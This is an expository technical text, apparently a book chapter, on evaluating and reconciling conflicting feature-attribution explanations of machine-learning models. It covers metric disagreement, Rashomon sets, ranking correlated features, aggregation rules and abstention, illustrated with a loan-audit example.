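Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these metrics apply to explanations that simply name the important features. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the named features remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the named features are removed, so higher is better. Suppose a model gives 0.6 points to anyone with a permanent job or a guarantor, and 0.4 for a clean credit record. For an applicant with all three, who scores 1, compare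 two explanations that each name one feature:

| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Clean record | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The job is the better explanation by sufficiency, and the credit record is the better one by comprehensiveness. Neither metric is mistaken, because sufficiency measures how far a feature would get the applicant by itself, while comprehensiveness measures how much she would lose without it.

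Larger comparisons find partial agreement at best. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a metric that builds a predictor from an explanation and tests it on new data. The paper ranks four explanation methods by this metric and by five established ones, in each of 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split. The new metric's rankings had an average correlation of 0.45 with those of one established faithfulness metric and 0.43 with those of another, infidelity. With four methods, the correlation is 0.4 if the top-ranked method drops to third place and the next two each move up one.

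In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 17 metrics to 13 methods on models that read scanned documents. Several faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly, but the researchers judged the infidelity and monotonicity metrics unreliable. Occlusion was the best method overall, though part of its lead may come from the fact that it removes features, as many faithfulness metrics do. Agreement among such metrics could reflect their shared design, just as agreement among similar explanation methods can.

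High faithfulness scores also don't guarantee that an explanation helps people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that three faithfulness metrics, including deletion and insertion, poorly predicted how useful attributions were in practice.

Sarpong and Commey advise using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. This makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result, but the analyst still needs a reason to trust any of the metrics. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing metrics, as well as methods, on known answers. On a model with a planted dependence, a sound metric should score the correct explanation above a wrong one, and an analyst can check that it does before using the metric on a real model.

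### Drawing up a shortlist

Suppose an auditor suspects that a single yes-or-no field decides some of the bank's loan applications. She could choose a method as follows:

1. Copy the bank's training data, assign the decisions at random and add a made-up yes-or-no field that matches them.
2. Train the same kind of model the bank uses. Check that it is almost always right with the field and right about half the time without it.
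3. Run every candidate method with the settings planned for the audit, and count how often the made-up field comes first.
4. Repeat the trial with a field that matters only in combination with another, since gender might work that way.
5. Train a model on the bank's real applications with shuffled decisions, and drop any method whose explanations hardly differ from those for the real model.

The last step works even for models without weights to randomise, such as random forests. The auditor should set the pass mark before the trial. If several methods pass, she can use the one that found the made-up field most often, whatever it shows about Alice.

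## Checking whether equally accurate models give the same explanation

Even a method that passes every test explains only one model at a time, and an equally accurate model might have refused Alice for different reasons. Evidence from the deployed model can settle whether that model used income, but it is weak evidence that income matters for whether people repay if an equally accurate model doesn't use income.

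Researchers often treat an explanation of a model as evidence about the data. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers, mostly from business research, that relied on SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% of the papers did this, compared with 16.1% of those in leading journals.

To support the second claim, an analyst has to consider the whole Rashomon set. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, such as all linear formulas or all small decision trees, it is

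$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $L$ is a model's error on the data, $f^*$ is the best model in the class, and the margin $\varepsilon$ is how much extra error a model can have and still count as good.

### A family of models with identical predictions

Suppose that each loan application has a credit-record score $c$ and two salary fields, $a$ from the applicant and $b$ from her employer, which always match. Consider the models

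$$f = 3c + wa + (1 - w)b$$

Since $a = b$, the salary terms always add up to $a$. Each applicant's score is therefore the same for every $w$ from 0 to 1, and more data of this kind can't help us choose between those values. The models are equally good, even with a margin of zero.

For an applicant with $a = b = c = 1$ and a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give these contributions:

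| Model | Credit record ($c$) | Applicant's salary field ($a$) | Employer's salary field ($b$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 0$ | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| $w = 0.5$ | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $w = 0.9$ | 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| $w = 1$ | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Each row is correct for its own model. For every $w$, the credit record outranks the applicant's salary field, and the two salary fields together contribute 1. But the applicant's salary field outranks the employer's only when $w$ is above 0.5.

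The bank can still find out which of these models it has. If it raises $a$ by 1 and leaves $b$ alone, the score rises by $w$. This test shows whether the deployed model uses the applicant's field, although the data can't show which field matters for repayment.

### The range of a feature's importance

One way to describe the whole set is to report the highest and lowest importance that a feature has in any good model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call this range model class reliance. They first define how much a single model relies on a feature:

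$$\text{MR}(f) = \frac{\text{error of } f \text{ with the feature scrambled}}{\text{error of } f \text{ on the original data}}$$

Scrambling a feature gives each applicant the value of another applicant drawn at random. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means its error doubles when the feature is scrambled.

In the salary example, let the outcome be $3c + a$ plus random noise, where the noise, the salary and the credit record are unrelated and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Every model in the family then has a squared error of 1. Scrambling $a$ raises the error to $1 + 2w^2$, so reliance on the applicant's salary field ranges from 1 to 3, while reliance on the credit record is always 19. The definition also works for groups of features. Scrambling both salary fields together, so that they still match, triples the error whatever $w$ is. If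 an analyst reported only the separate ranges, readers might conclude that salary is dispensable, when only one of the two copies is.

A Rashomon set usually contains infinitely many models, or far too many to list. Fisher and colleagues instead treat finding the highest and lowest reliance as optimisation problems. Their procedure calculates outer limits on the range for any margin and tightens them near the margin of interest. They worked this out for linear models and for kernel regression, a more flexible method that predicts from similarity to known cases, but left neural networks as an open problem.

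### Statements on which all good models agree

A range for each feature doesn't show whether one feature always outranks another, since two ranges can overlap even if the order is the same in every model. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, check such statements directly. They keep a feature only if its contribution has the same sign in every good model, and rank one feature above another only if every good model does. The result is a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs undecided. For the applicant above, it would put the credit record above both salary fields and leave those two unranked. (At the ends of the family one salary field contributes exactly zero, so a strict version of the sign rule would drop both.)

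In one example, five neural networks learned a formula in which two features play interchangeable roles. For the chosen input, four networks ranked the second feature above the first. The fifth, which had the second-lowest test error, ranked the first above the second. Explaining the average of the five models' predictions gave the features scores of 4.65 and 3.90, which suggests a difference that doesn't exist in the formula. The partial order doesn't rank either feature above the other.

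When a set of models is too large to list, Laberge and colleagues use a method that depends on the kind of model. Linear models need no approximation, because the good ones fill an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, in the space of possible weights. A formula then gives the highest and lowest contributions, and the spread between them grows with the square root of the margin. In the salary example, a margin of 0.04 lets the credit record's weight vary from 2.8 to 3.2.

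For random forests, they trained 1,000 trees on census data and considered every forest that averages at least 798 of them. The lowest contribution a feature can have in any such forest is the average of its 798 lowest contributions in single trees. They chose 798 because a worst-case calculation then put the error at no more than 17%, about three percentage points above that of the best model. Of the statements a single model would have given, 54% held in every forest considered. These forests are only part of the Rashomon set, so any disagreement among them is also a disagreement within the set, but a statement on which they all agree might fail in a good model outside the group.

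Requiring unanimity may seem too strict, since a statement is rejected if even one model in 1,000 contradicts it. Laberge and colleagues reply that this model is still good by the chosen standard, and that if it is less accurate than the rest, a slightly smaller margin will exclude it. Majority voting can also produce circular rankings, in which income outranks age, age outranks debt and debt outranks income, and the vote count depends on how the analyst sampled the models. But if the analyst has only a few models, they may be unanimous just because she didn't train one that would have disagreed.

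### Allowing for a different sample of data

The Rashomon set itself depends on the data. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) bootstrapped a dataset of 124 cases, creating 500 new versions by sampling cases with replacement. The number of good models per version ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. In one version, one feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models, where zero means no importance, so some good models could do without it. In another version, the same feature's importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would make it essential.

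Their remedy combines the results from all the versions. For each one, they find the good models and calculate the share in which feature $j$ has an importance of at most $k$. They then average these shares over the $B$ versions:

$$\text{RID}_j(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\text{number of good models for version } b \text{ with importance} \le k}{\text{number of good models for version } b}$$

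Suppose one version has 10 good models, 2 of which ignore the feature, and another has 10,000, of which 5,000 ignore it. The average of the two shares is 0.35. Pooling all the models would instead give almost 0.5, because nearly all of them come from the second version.

The calculation requires a list of good models for each version, which is feasible for small decision trees. Shorter lists may be enough. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared importance rankings from the best 10,000 trees with those from shorter lists. The rankings from the best 100 trees were similar to those from the best 10,000 (a Kendall's $\tau$ of at least 0.7) on 17 datasets, while those from the single best tree were similar on only five.

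Donnelly and colleagues prove that their method can recover a feature's true importance, but the proof assumes that models as accurate as the true process also assign each feature the same importance as that process does. The salary family violates this assumption. If only the applicant's field mattered, every $w$ would still fit equally well, and the method would spread the importance over both fields. Its output is also not the probability that a feature matters, because it weights all good models for a version equally, however plausible they are on other grounds.

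### How much good models disagree in practice

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared five models on 24 datasets. Four were built from decision trees (a random forest and three boosted models), and the fifth was logistic regression, a linear model. The paper compared explanations only where all five models made the same yes-or-no prediction, which was about 68% of cases. Over 93,510 comparisons, the average correlation between SHAP feature rankings was 0.68 for two tree models and 0.42 for a tree model and the linear one. On the COMPAS data, the main reason for a high-risk prediction was prior convictions in a boosted model but age in the linear one.

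The gap between kinds of model is probably real, but several details make its size uncertain. The linear model was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the others, so a strict accuracy margin would exclude it. Thackshanaramana computed SHAP values exactly for the trees but estimated them by sampling for the linear model. The gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08 with LIME on five datasets. Two models that both predict "high risk" may also assign it very different probabilities, which alone would change their explanations.

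In a further experiment, which the paper presents as its central result, two boosted models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while a boosted and a linear model averaged 0.37. However, the boosting program, XGBoost, doesn't sample cases or features at random by default, so a new seed may have reproduced the same model. The results for neural networks also fit the paper's title poorly, because two networks of the same design had an average correlation of 0.55, hardly more than the 0.51 to 0.53 between different kinds of model.

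Wang and colleagues used simulated data, so they could compare explanations with the formula that produced the outcomes. For each of 81 datasets, they took the ten best models they could find, all within three percentage points of accuracy, and ranked each model's features by average SHAP value. A typical feature's best and worst positions differed by about a tenth of the length of the ranking, but some features moved much further. In one dataset with 20 features, one feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another.

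They also found that low agreement between models' SHAP rankings is a useful warning sign. Across the datasets, agreement among the ten rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with how well a ranking matched the true order of importance. Agreement in the models' predictions was almost useless for this purpose (0.09). Agreement between rankings was less correlated with whether explanations got the direction of effects right (0.33). Agreement across models is better evidence than agreement between several methods applied to one model, because methods that faithfully describe the same model will all repeat its mistakes about the world. Still, all the simulated outcomes came from one family of formulas, and real data may behave differently.

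More data often reduces disagreement between models' explanations. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) trained good models of several kinds on increasingly large samples from five datasets. The models' SHAP explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 cases and gradually converged as the samples grew. But more data can't help with the two salary fields, because they match in every case the bank could collect.

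### Ranking correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, state the problem of the salary fields as a theorem about feature rankings. A ranking is faithful if it matches the order of importance in the model it explains, stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained, and complete if it orders every pair of features. If different training runs produce models that order some pair of features in opposite ways, no ranking can have all three properties.

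To prove this, suppose one run produces $w = 0.9$ and another $w = 0.1$. A faithful ranking has to put the applicant's salary field first for one model and the employer's first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, so it is wrong about one of them unless it leaves the order of the two fields undecided, in which case it isn't complete.

The argument assumes that both orders occur. Caraker and colleagues show that each order occurs half the time when two correlated features play interchangeable roles and training is random without favouring either one. The assumption can fail if training always produces the same model, if the algorithm has a built-in preference, or if one feature is clearly more important. For example, income and age may be correlated, yet every good model might rank income first. So the paper's claim that ranking correlated features is a coin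 flip is too broad. In its simulations, single models reversed the order of correlated features in 16% to 19% of comparisons. The paper also derives a formula for how much a boosted model exaggerates the importance of whichever feature it uses first. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts an importance ratio of 5.3 between the two features, but the observed ratio was 2.0 for the simplest trees and 1.3 for trees three levels deep.

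The proposed solution is to retrain the model many times with different seeds and average each feature's importance. With 25 models, reversals in the simulations fell to between 3% and 4%. (The paper's summary promises less than 1%.) The number of models needed depends on the average gap $\Delta$ between two features and on the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that gap from one run to the next. To get the order wrong at most 5% of the time requires

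$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

A gap of 0.15 standard deviations, as between two measurements of tumour size in a breast-cancer dataset, requires about 120 models. If there is no gap, no number of models is enough, and the right result is a tie. Caraker and colleagues therefore report a pair as tied when the average gap is less than $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{M}$.

Averaging over retrained models keeps the explanation method fixed and varies only the model, unlike averaging over explanation methods. It shows what a training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from what a particular model does. If the deployed model has $w = 0.9$ and the average is 0.5, the average is wrong about the deployed model. For work on a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues advise also reporting its own SHAP values, with a warning that they are unstable. Retraining with new seeds also doesn't change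 the kind of model, so the average can't reveal that a linear model would have had a different explanation. Wang and colleagues averaged over ten models of different kinds and found that this modestly improved how well SHAP identified the direction of effects, but some explanations were still badly wrong.

### Choosing the margin and the models

A slightly different margin can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that the two salary fields are no longer identical but have a correlation of 0.99, that both matter equally for the outcome, and that the class contains every linear model. The noise again has a variance of 1, so the best model has an error of 1. The weight of the applicant's field can then differ from its best value of 0.5 by up to $\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1 - 0.99^2)}$:

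| Margin | Weight of the applicant's salary field | Do all good models give it a positive weight? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05 to 0.95 | Yes |
| 0.006 | −0.05 to 1.05 | No |

An analyst who wants to say the applicant's field matters could choose a margin of 0.4% of the error, one who wants to call the evidence ambiguous could choose 0.6%, and neither choice would look strange in a report.

The choice of model class can matter just as much. In the original family, where the two fields always match, $w = 5$ predicts as well as any other value, because the second weight becomes −4 and the two weights still add up to 1. The applicant's salary field then outranks the credit record. So the credit record always comes first only if the analyst excludes negative weights. That may be reasonable, since nobody expects a higher salary to make default more likely, but the analyst has to state it.

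Laberge and colleagues choose the margin by plotting how many statements remain at each value and looking for a bend in the curve, where a slightly larger margin wouldn't overturn many of them. They concede that nobody knows what a good value is. In their study of house prices, they kept only one feature from each strongly correlated pair and chose the type of curve for which agreement fell most slowly as the margin grew. They give reasons for both decisions, but both tend to increase the agreement they can report. Someone less careful could make the same decisions to protect a favoured statement, or search the set for a model with a convenient explanation and deploy it.

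The analyst would do better to base the margin on something other than the explanations, such as the precision of the test. With 2,000 test cases and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points, so it may be hard to tell whether a model that scores half a point lower is really worse. Comparing two models on the same cases is more precise if they make mostly the same errors. Another option is to use the loss of accuracy that the bank would accept for other reasons, such as to get a simpler model. The analyst can also report the largest margin at which each statement still holds. In the last example, the applicant's field has a positive weight in every good model up to a margin of about 0.005, and readers can judge whether that is enough.

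### Auditing one deployed model

Other equally accurate models don't matter to an auditor who is asking whether the model that refused Alice used gender. Bob's test already showed that it did, and the bank can't defend itself by citing models that ignore gender. The theorem about correlated features doesn't make her finding a matter of chance either, because the random choices in training are over and the model is fixed.

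The other models matter when she asks whether the bank needed to use gender. If the lowest reliance on gender in the set is 1, some model predicts about as well without it, so the bank could have avoided using it. The set also matters if the bank retrains its model every few months, because applicants with identical finances might then receive different reasons in March and June, although nothing about lending has changed.

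An auditor may also lack access to the model. COMPAS, the commercial tool that scored the defendants in the COMPAS data, is secret, but many of its scores are public. Fisher and colleagues studied models that predict these scores well and measured how much any of them relied on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the main factors in the scores. To conclude this, they had to assume that at least one good model in the class they studied relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

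Laberge and colleagues used a similar approach to compare two defendants. A 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences scored 6 out of 10, and a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences scored 3. In the best-fitting model, race helped to explain the younger man's higher score. Among models with an error at most 2% higher, some gave race a contribution in the opposite direction, but all gave his age a positive contribution and ranked it first. So the scores can be explained without racial bias against him, but that doesn't prove COMPAS ignored his race. Laberge and colleagues warn against treating their result as a fact about COMPAS, because their models used seven features and COMPAS uses 137.

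## Combining explanations or declining to answer

An auditor with one model to explain may find that several methods pass her trials but give conflicting attributions for Alice's refusal. She can report the attributions from the method that did best in the trials, combine the attributions by a rule (aggregation), or decline to report the parts on which they conflict (abstention). Aggregation and abstention keep her from picking the most convincing result only if she sets the rule before she sees the attributions.

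### Rules for combining attributions

Suppose that two methods score how strongly three features counted against Alice, each on its own scale. The lower rows combine the scores in different ways:

| | Income | Years in work | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Method B | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Average share of each method's total | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Average after min-max scaling | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0 |
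| Average rank | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Votes, two per method | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Scores must be on a common scale before they can be averaged, and the choice of scale can change which feature ranks first. If the auditor divides each method's scores by their total, years in work ranks first. Min-max scaling, which sets each method's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1, puts income first because it stretches the small gaps between method A's scores.

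Combining ranks or votes avoids the problem of scale by ignoring the sizes of the scores. Averaging ranks treats the gap between first and second place as equal to the gap between any other adjacent places. Voting counts how many methods list a feature among their top few, so the result depends on the length of the lists. If each method listed three features, all three features here would tie. A stricter rule keeps only the features that every method lists. A single miss removes a feature, so this rule assumes that no method often misses important ones.

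A weighted average assumes that somebody knows which methods deserve more weight. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a measure of how fairly explanations treat different groups, lets users set the weights or optimise them. In the example, with scores expressed as shares of the total, income ranks first once method A's weight exceeds 0.79. An analyst who sets the weights after seeing the scores can therefore choose which feature ranks first.

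Scores with opposite signs can also cancel when averaged. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) give the example of three methods that score a feature $v$, $v$ and $-2v$. The average is zero, although every score has a magnitude of at least $|v|$. Their rule averages ranks instead, and ranks a feature lower if the methods disagree about its sign, but doesn't remove it.

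### Why averaging can help

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, borrow an argument that statisticians use for averages of predictions. Let $t$ be the true score of a feature, $e_1, \dots, e_J$ the scores from $J$ methods, and $\bar e$ their average. Each method's error splits into two parts:

$$e_j - t = (e_j - \bar e) + (\bar e - t)$$

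Squaring both sides and averaging over the methods also produces a product of the two parts, but this vanishes because the deviations from an average add up to zero. Rearranging gives

$$(\bar e - t)^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (e_j - t)^2 - \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2$$

The squared error of the average equals the methods' mean squared error minus their spread. Since the spread can't be negative, the average is never worse than a typical method, but it can be worse than the best one. Take scores of 1, 2 and 3:

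| True score | Mean squared error of the methods | Spread | Squared error of the average | Squared error of the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.67 | 0.67 | 4 | 1 |

When the true value is 2, the errors cancel and the average is exact. When it is 0, all three methods err in the same direction, and averaging can't remove their shared error. The spread is the same in both rows, so someone who sees only the three scores can't tell which case applies.

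If $J$ methods share the same bias $b$ and have independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of their average is $b^2 + \sigma^2/J$. Adding methods reduces only the second term. Averaging therefore works best for repeated runs of one randomized method, such as LIME, where the noise really is independent. Averaging 25 runs divides the variance by 25 but does not change any bias.

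The argument also assumes that a true score exists and that all the methods estimate it. Methods that use different references, for example, measure different quantities, so their average may not correspond to any of them.

### How plain averages perform

Rieger and Hansen averaged five methods on five image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They scored each explanation with a deletion test on about 300 segments per image, where higher scores are better:

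| Network | Best single method | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 78.7 (GradCAM) | 79.9 |
| ResNet101 | 77.8 (GradCAM) | 81.1 |
| ResNet50 | 80.9 (Guided Backpropagation) | 80.9 |
| VGG19 | 86.1 (GradCAM) | 86.6 |
| Xception | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 |

The paper says the average beat every individual method on every network, but on ResNet50 it only tied with the best one. A variant that gives less weight to pixels where the methods disagree added at most 0.5 points. On MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, averaging brought little or no gain over the best method.

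The best method changed from one network to the next, so an average is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which method suits her model. But the scores don't show that the average is free of faults shared by the methods in it. One of the five was Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones.

*Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022) compared ten rules for combining seven methods, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 pictures of German traffic signs. The plain average did nearly as well as any other rule. On ImageNet, it beat each individual method in the insertion test but not in the deletion test. The best rule overall subtracts half the methods' standard deviation from their average at each pixel. The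 researchers tuned it only on ImageNet, where it raised the insertion score from 0.381 to 0.390. On the traffic signs, it raised the score from 0.674 to 0.680.

They also found that min-max scaling gave the best insertion score, while dividing the scores by their total or length gave the best deletion score. When they added methods in order of quality, the fourth, fifth and seventh lowered the insertion score, and combining only two methods gave the best deletion score. They still recommend combining everything available, because the losses were small and testing each method is tedious. An auditor who has already tested each method on cases with known answers has no reason to include the ones that failed.

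Averages may also be harder to manipulate. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, consider an attacker who makes tiny changes to an image so that its explanation resembles that of another image. In figures from their 2019 paper, such attacks raised the correlation with the other image's explanation by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods and by 0.54 for an average of three, even though the attacker knew exactly how the average worked. An increase of 0.54 is still a large distortion, and the attacker in this experiment couldn't alter the network. Rieger and Hansen report that earlier attacks that changed the network's weights worked against all the explanation methods considered, so an average offers little protection from a bank that trains its own model to mislead.

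### Weights that optimise a metric

When the methods gave 1, 2 and 3 and the truth was 0, the best weighted average would have given all the weight to the first method. Nobody can find such weights without knowing the truth, but a quality metric can stand in for it. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose the weights separately for each prediction by solving

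$$\min_{\omega}\; Q\Bigl(\sum_i \omega_i\, \phi^i\Bigr) \quad \text{with } \omega_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i \omega_i = 1$$

Here $\phi^i$ is the attribution from method $i$, and $Q$ is a metric on which lower is better, such as infidelity. To compute infidelity, we change the input at random, use the attribution to predict how much the output will change, and average the squared difference between the predicted and actual changes. For metrics like infidelity, a computer can find the best weights quickly. Since the rule may give one method all the weight, the best combination can't score worse on $Q$ than the best single method.

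Decker and colleagues chose the weights using 50 random changes per image and scored the results on 200 new ones. These are the infidelity scores on five networks:

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Weights optimised for infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
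| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain average did worse than the best single method on all five, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly. The optimised average, in the last column, did best on the metric used to choose its weights. This shows that 50 changes were enough to find good weights, but not that the explanations are better in other ways. The optimised average also did best on a related correlation measure, and when the researchers replaced pixels with zeros or the image's mean instead of blurring them.

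In a different test on ResNet18, removing the 10% of pixels ranked highest by Guided Backpropagation alone lowered the model's confidence by 3.09 on the paper's scale. The drop was 2.66 for the average optimised for infidelity. It was largest, and so best, at 3.36 for an average optimised for robustness, meaning that small changes to the image hardly alter the explanation. Robustness is a risky goal by itself, because a method that returned the same heatmap for every image would be perfectly robust. Guided Backpropagation was the most robust single method on three of the five networks in that experiment.

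The optimal weights varied greatly between images, often across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A fixed rule sets the weights, so this variation isn't cherry-picking, but it makes cases harder to compare, and the analyst should therefore report the weights too. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness shared by all the methods can carry over into the combination, and recommend using a diverse set of methods.

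*WISCA* (Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés, 2025) instead sets weights by the model's confidence. It applies min-max scaling and then multiplies each local explanation by $1 - 4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. An explanation therefore has no weight at $p = 0.5$ and almost full weight at $p = 0.99$. The researchers tested it with six explanation methods and six kinds of model on six synthetic datasets, in which three or four of 10 to 75 features determined the outcome. WISCA ranked all of those features at the top in four datasets, according to a scoring formula the researchers devised, and simple voting did so in three. The geometric mean did badly because a single score of zero makes a feature's combined score zero, however highly the other methods rate it.

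According to the paper, WISCA's results resembled those of the most reliable single method, which is useful if nobody knows beforehand which method that is. But the test compares explanations with the formula that generated the data, which a model may not have learned. Voting did worst on datasets where the nearest-neighbour model predicted poorly. The researchers count this against voting, but a faithful explanation of a poor model might well name the wrong features. On real data about cervical cancer, WISCA highlighted the patient's identification number for two of the six models. That number has no medical meaning, but if those models really used it, this was the most valuable finding in the study.

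### When an average describes neither method

In their loan-default study, Pratama and Tseng applied min-max scaling to SHAP and LIME scores and averaged them, hoping that consensus would suppress each method's quirks. But LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. They conclude that averaging rankings with conflicting orders produces a third ranking that is "an artefact of the normalisation". The order of income and years in work also depended on the scaling in the example of Alice's three features. Since the two methods mostly named the same features, Pratama and Tseng prefer to take the intersection or union of the lists and leave out the order.

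Their average also discarded the signs of the scores. Income had its more common sign for only 53% of the applicants they examined, so saying that income generally raises risk, or generally lowers it, would be wrong for almost half of them. In one case, a language model turned the top four features into a written explanation. It said that the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing raised the risk, when their scores all pointed to lower risk, and it left out the loan amount, which had by far the highest score. The averaging wasn't the only cause, because the prompt included the direction of each feature it listed. Pratama and Tseng document this one failure but don't estimate how often such failures happen.

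Another problem arises when several methods are nearly the same. Suppose that a feature has no effect, but three versions of SHAP score it at 3 because of a common flaw, while LIME correctly scores it at 0. The plain average is 2.25, and a vote favours SHAP three to one. Averaging the SHAP versions first and then averaging the result with LIME gives 1.5. If the SHAP versions had been right, this grouping would have increased the error. It is still justified because three near-copies provide little more evidence than one, whichever side is right. The analyst should group the methods by design before seeing any results; otherwise she could promote a favourite by adding more versions of it.

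### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Instead of combining conflicting explanations, developers can train the model to produce fewer conflicts. Schwarzschild and colleagues do this by minimising

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{prediction error} - \lambda\,(0.75\, r_s + 0.25\, r_p)$$

where $r_s$ and $r_p$ are the rank correlation and Pearson's correlation between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. A higher $\lambda$ gives agreement more weight. With $\lambda = 0.5$, pairwise agreement between those two methods rose from 87% to 96% on the housing data, on cases the network hadn't seen in training.

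The methods might agree only because their output has become meaningless. To check, the researchers added random features with no predictive value. On electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of these among its top five features in 11.8% of cases for an ordinary network and 9.1% for a network trained for agreement. For SmoothGrad on a banking dataset, the share fell from 43.1% to less than 1%.

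These results are evidence against one kind of failure, assigning importance to useless features, but they don't show whether the methods find every feature the network uses. In the earlier one-feature example, Integrated Gradients and SHAP agreed perfectly and still missed the direction of the effect. Developers could test for missed features by planting a known dependence in networks trained with and without the penalty and comparing how often each method finds it.

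The penalty made the networks more nearly linear, but that alone does not seem to explain the agreement. When Schwarzschild and colleagues made other networks more linear by penalising large weights, agreement hardly improved. They say agreement is useful in practice because the choice of method then matters less, but they leave open whether people would make better judgements about such models.

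### Declining to answer

An abstention rule reports a result only if it passes a stated threshold. For instance, an auditor might name income as a main reason only if at least three of six methods display it convincingly. Using the earlier assumptions, each method independently does so with a probability of 0.6 if the dependence is real and 0.1 if it isn't:

| Methods that must agree | Chance of reporting a false dependence | Chance of reporting a real one |
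|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 0.47 | 0.996 |
| 2 of 6 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.016 | 0.82 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.001 | 0.54 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.000001 | 0.05 |

Reporting the most convincing of six displays corresponds to the top row. Requiring three methods to agree removes nearly all false reports and misses about a fifth of the real dependences, while requiring all six leaves the auditor with almost nothing to report. These figures assume the methods are independent. If the six methods form three pairs that always give the same result, a threshold of three reports a false dependence with probability 0.028 and a real one with probability 0.65. If all six always give the same result, the threshold makes no difference.

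Vascotto and colleagues set a threshold for stability. They create at least 100 slightly altered versions of a case, drop those for which the model predicts a different class, and calculate the average rank correlation between the original explanation and the explanations of the rest. A case is "robust" if this average is at least 0.80 and similar cases also tend to reach 0.80. It is "uncertain" if it reaches 0.80 but similar cases tend not to, and "non-robust" otherwise. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) extends the approach to several models at once.

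The share of cases that pass depends heavily on how they combine their three explanation methods:

| Dataset | Robust, with their rank-based rule | Robust, with a plain average |
|---|---|---|
| White wine | 7.5% | 56.5% |
| Cancer | 62.0% | 100% |
| Bank marketing | 65.2% | 44.6% |
| Home-equity credit (HELOC) | 62.8% | 60.6% |
| Mushrooms | 0% | 0% |

No explanation passed the threshold on the mushroom data, although the model classified every training case correctly. Vascotto and colleagues suggest choosing a lower threshold for such datasets, based on how the share of robust cases changes with the threshold. That would produce more answers, but someone could also lower the threshold to let through a particular explanation they want to report.

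To check their labels, they compared the predictions of three networks. On the home-equity data, the networks agreed on 82% of the cases with stable explanations and 56% of the others. On a dataset of dried beans, agreement was about the same for both groups (95% and 96%). Even a clear difference would show only that the labels identify cases on which models disagree, and a stable explanation can still be unfaithful.

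*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) goes further and trains a system to withhold the prediction itself when the model can't provide a satisfactory explanation, and leave the decision to a person. However, its standard for a good explanation includes being plausible to the user. This would be a mistake in an audit, because the system might reject a faithful explanation that reveals an unexpected reliance on gender.

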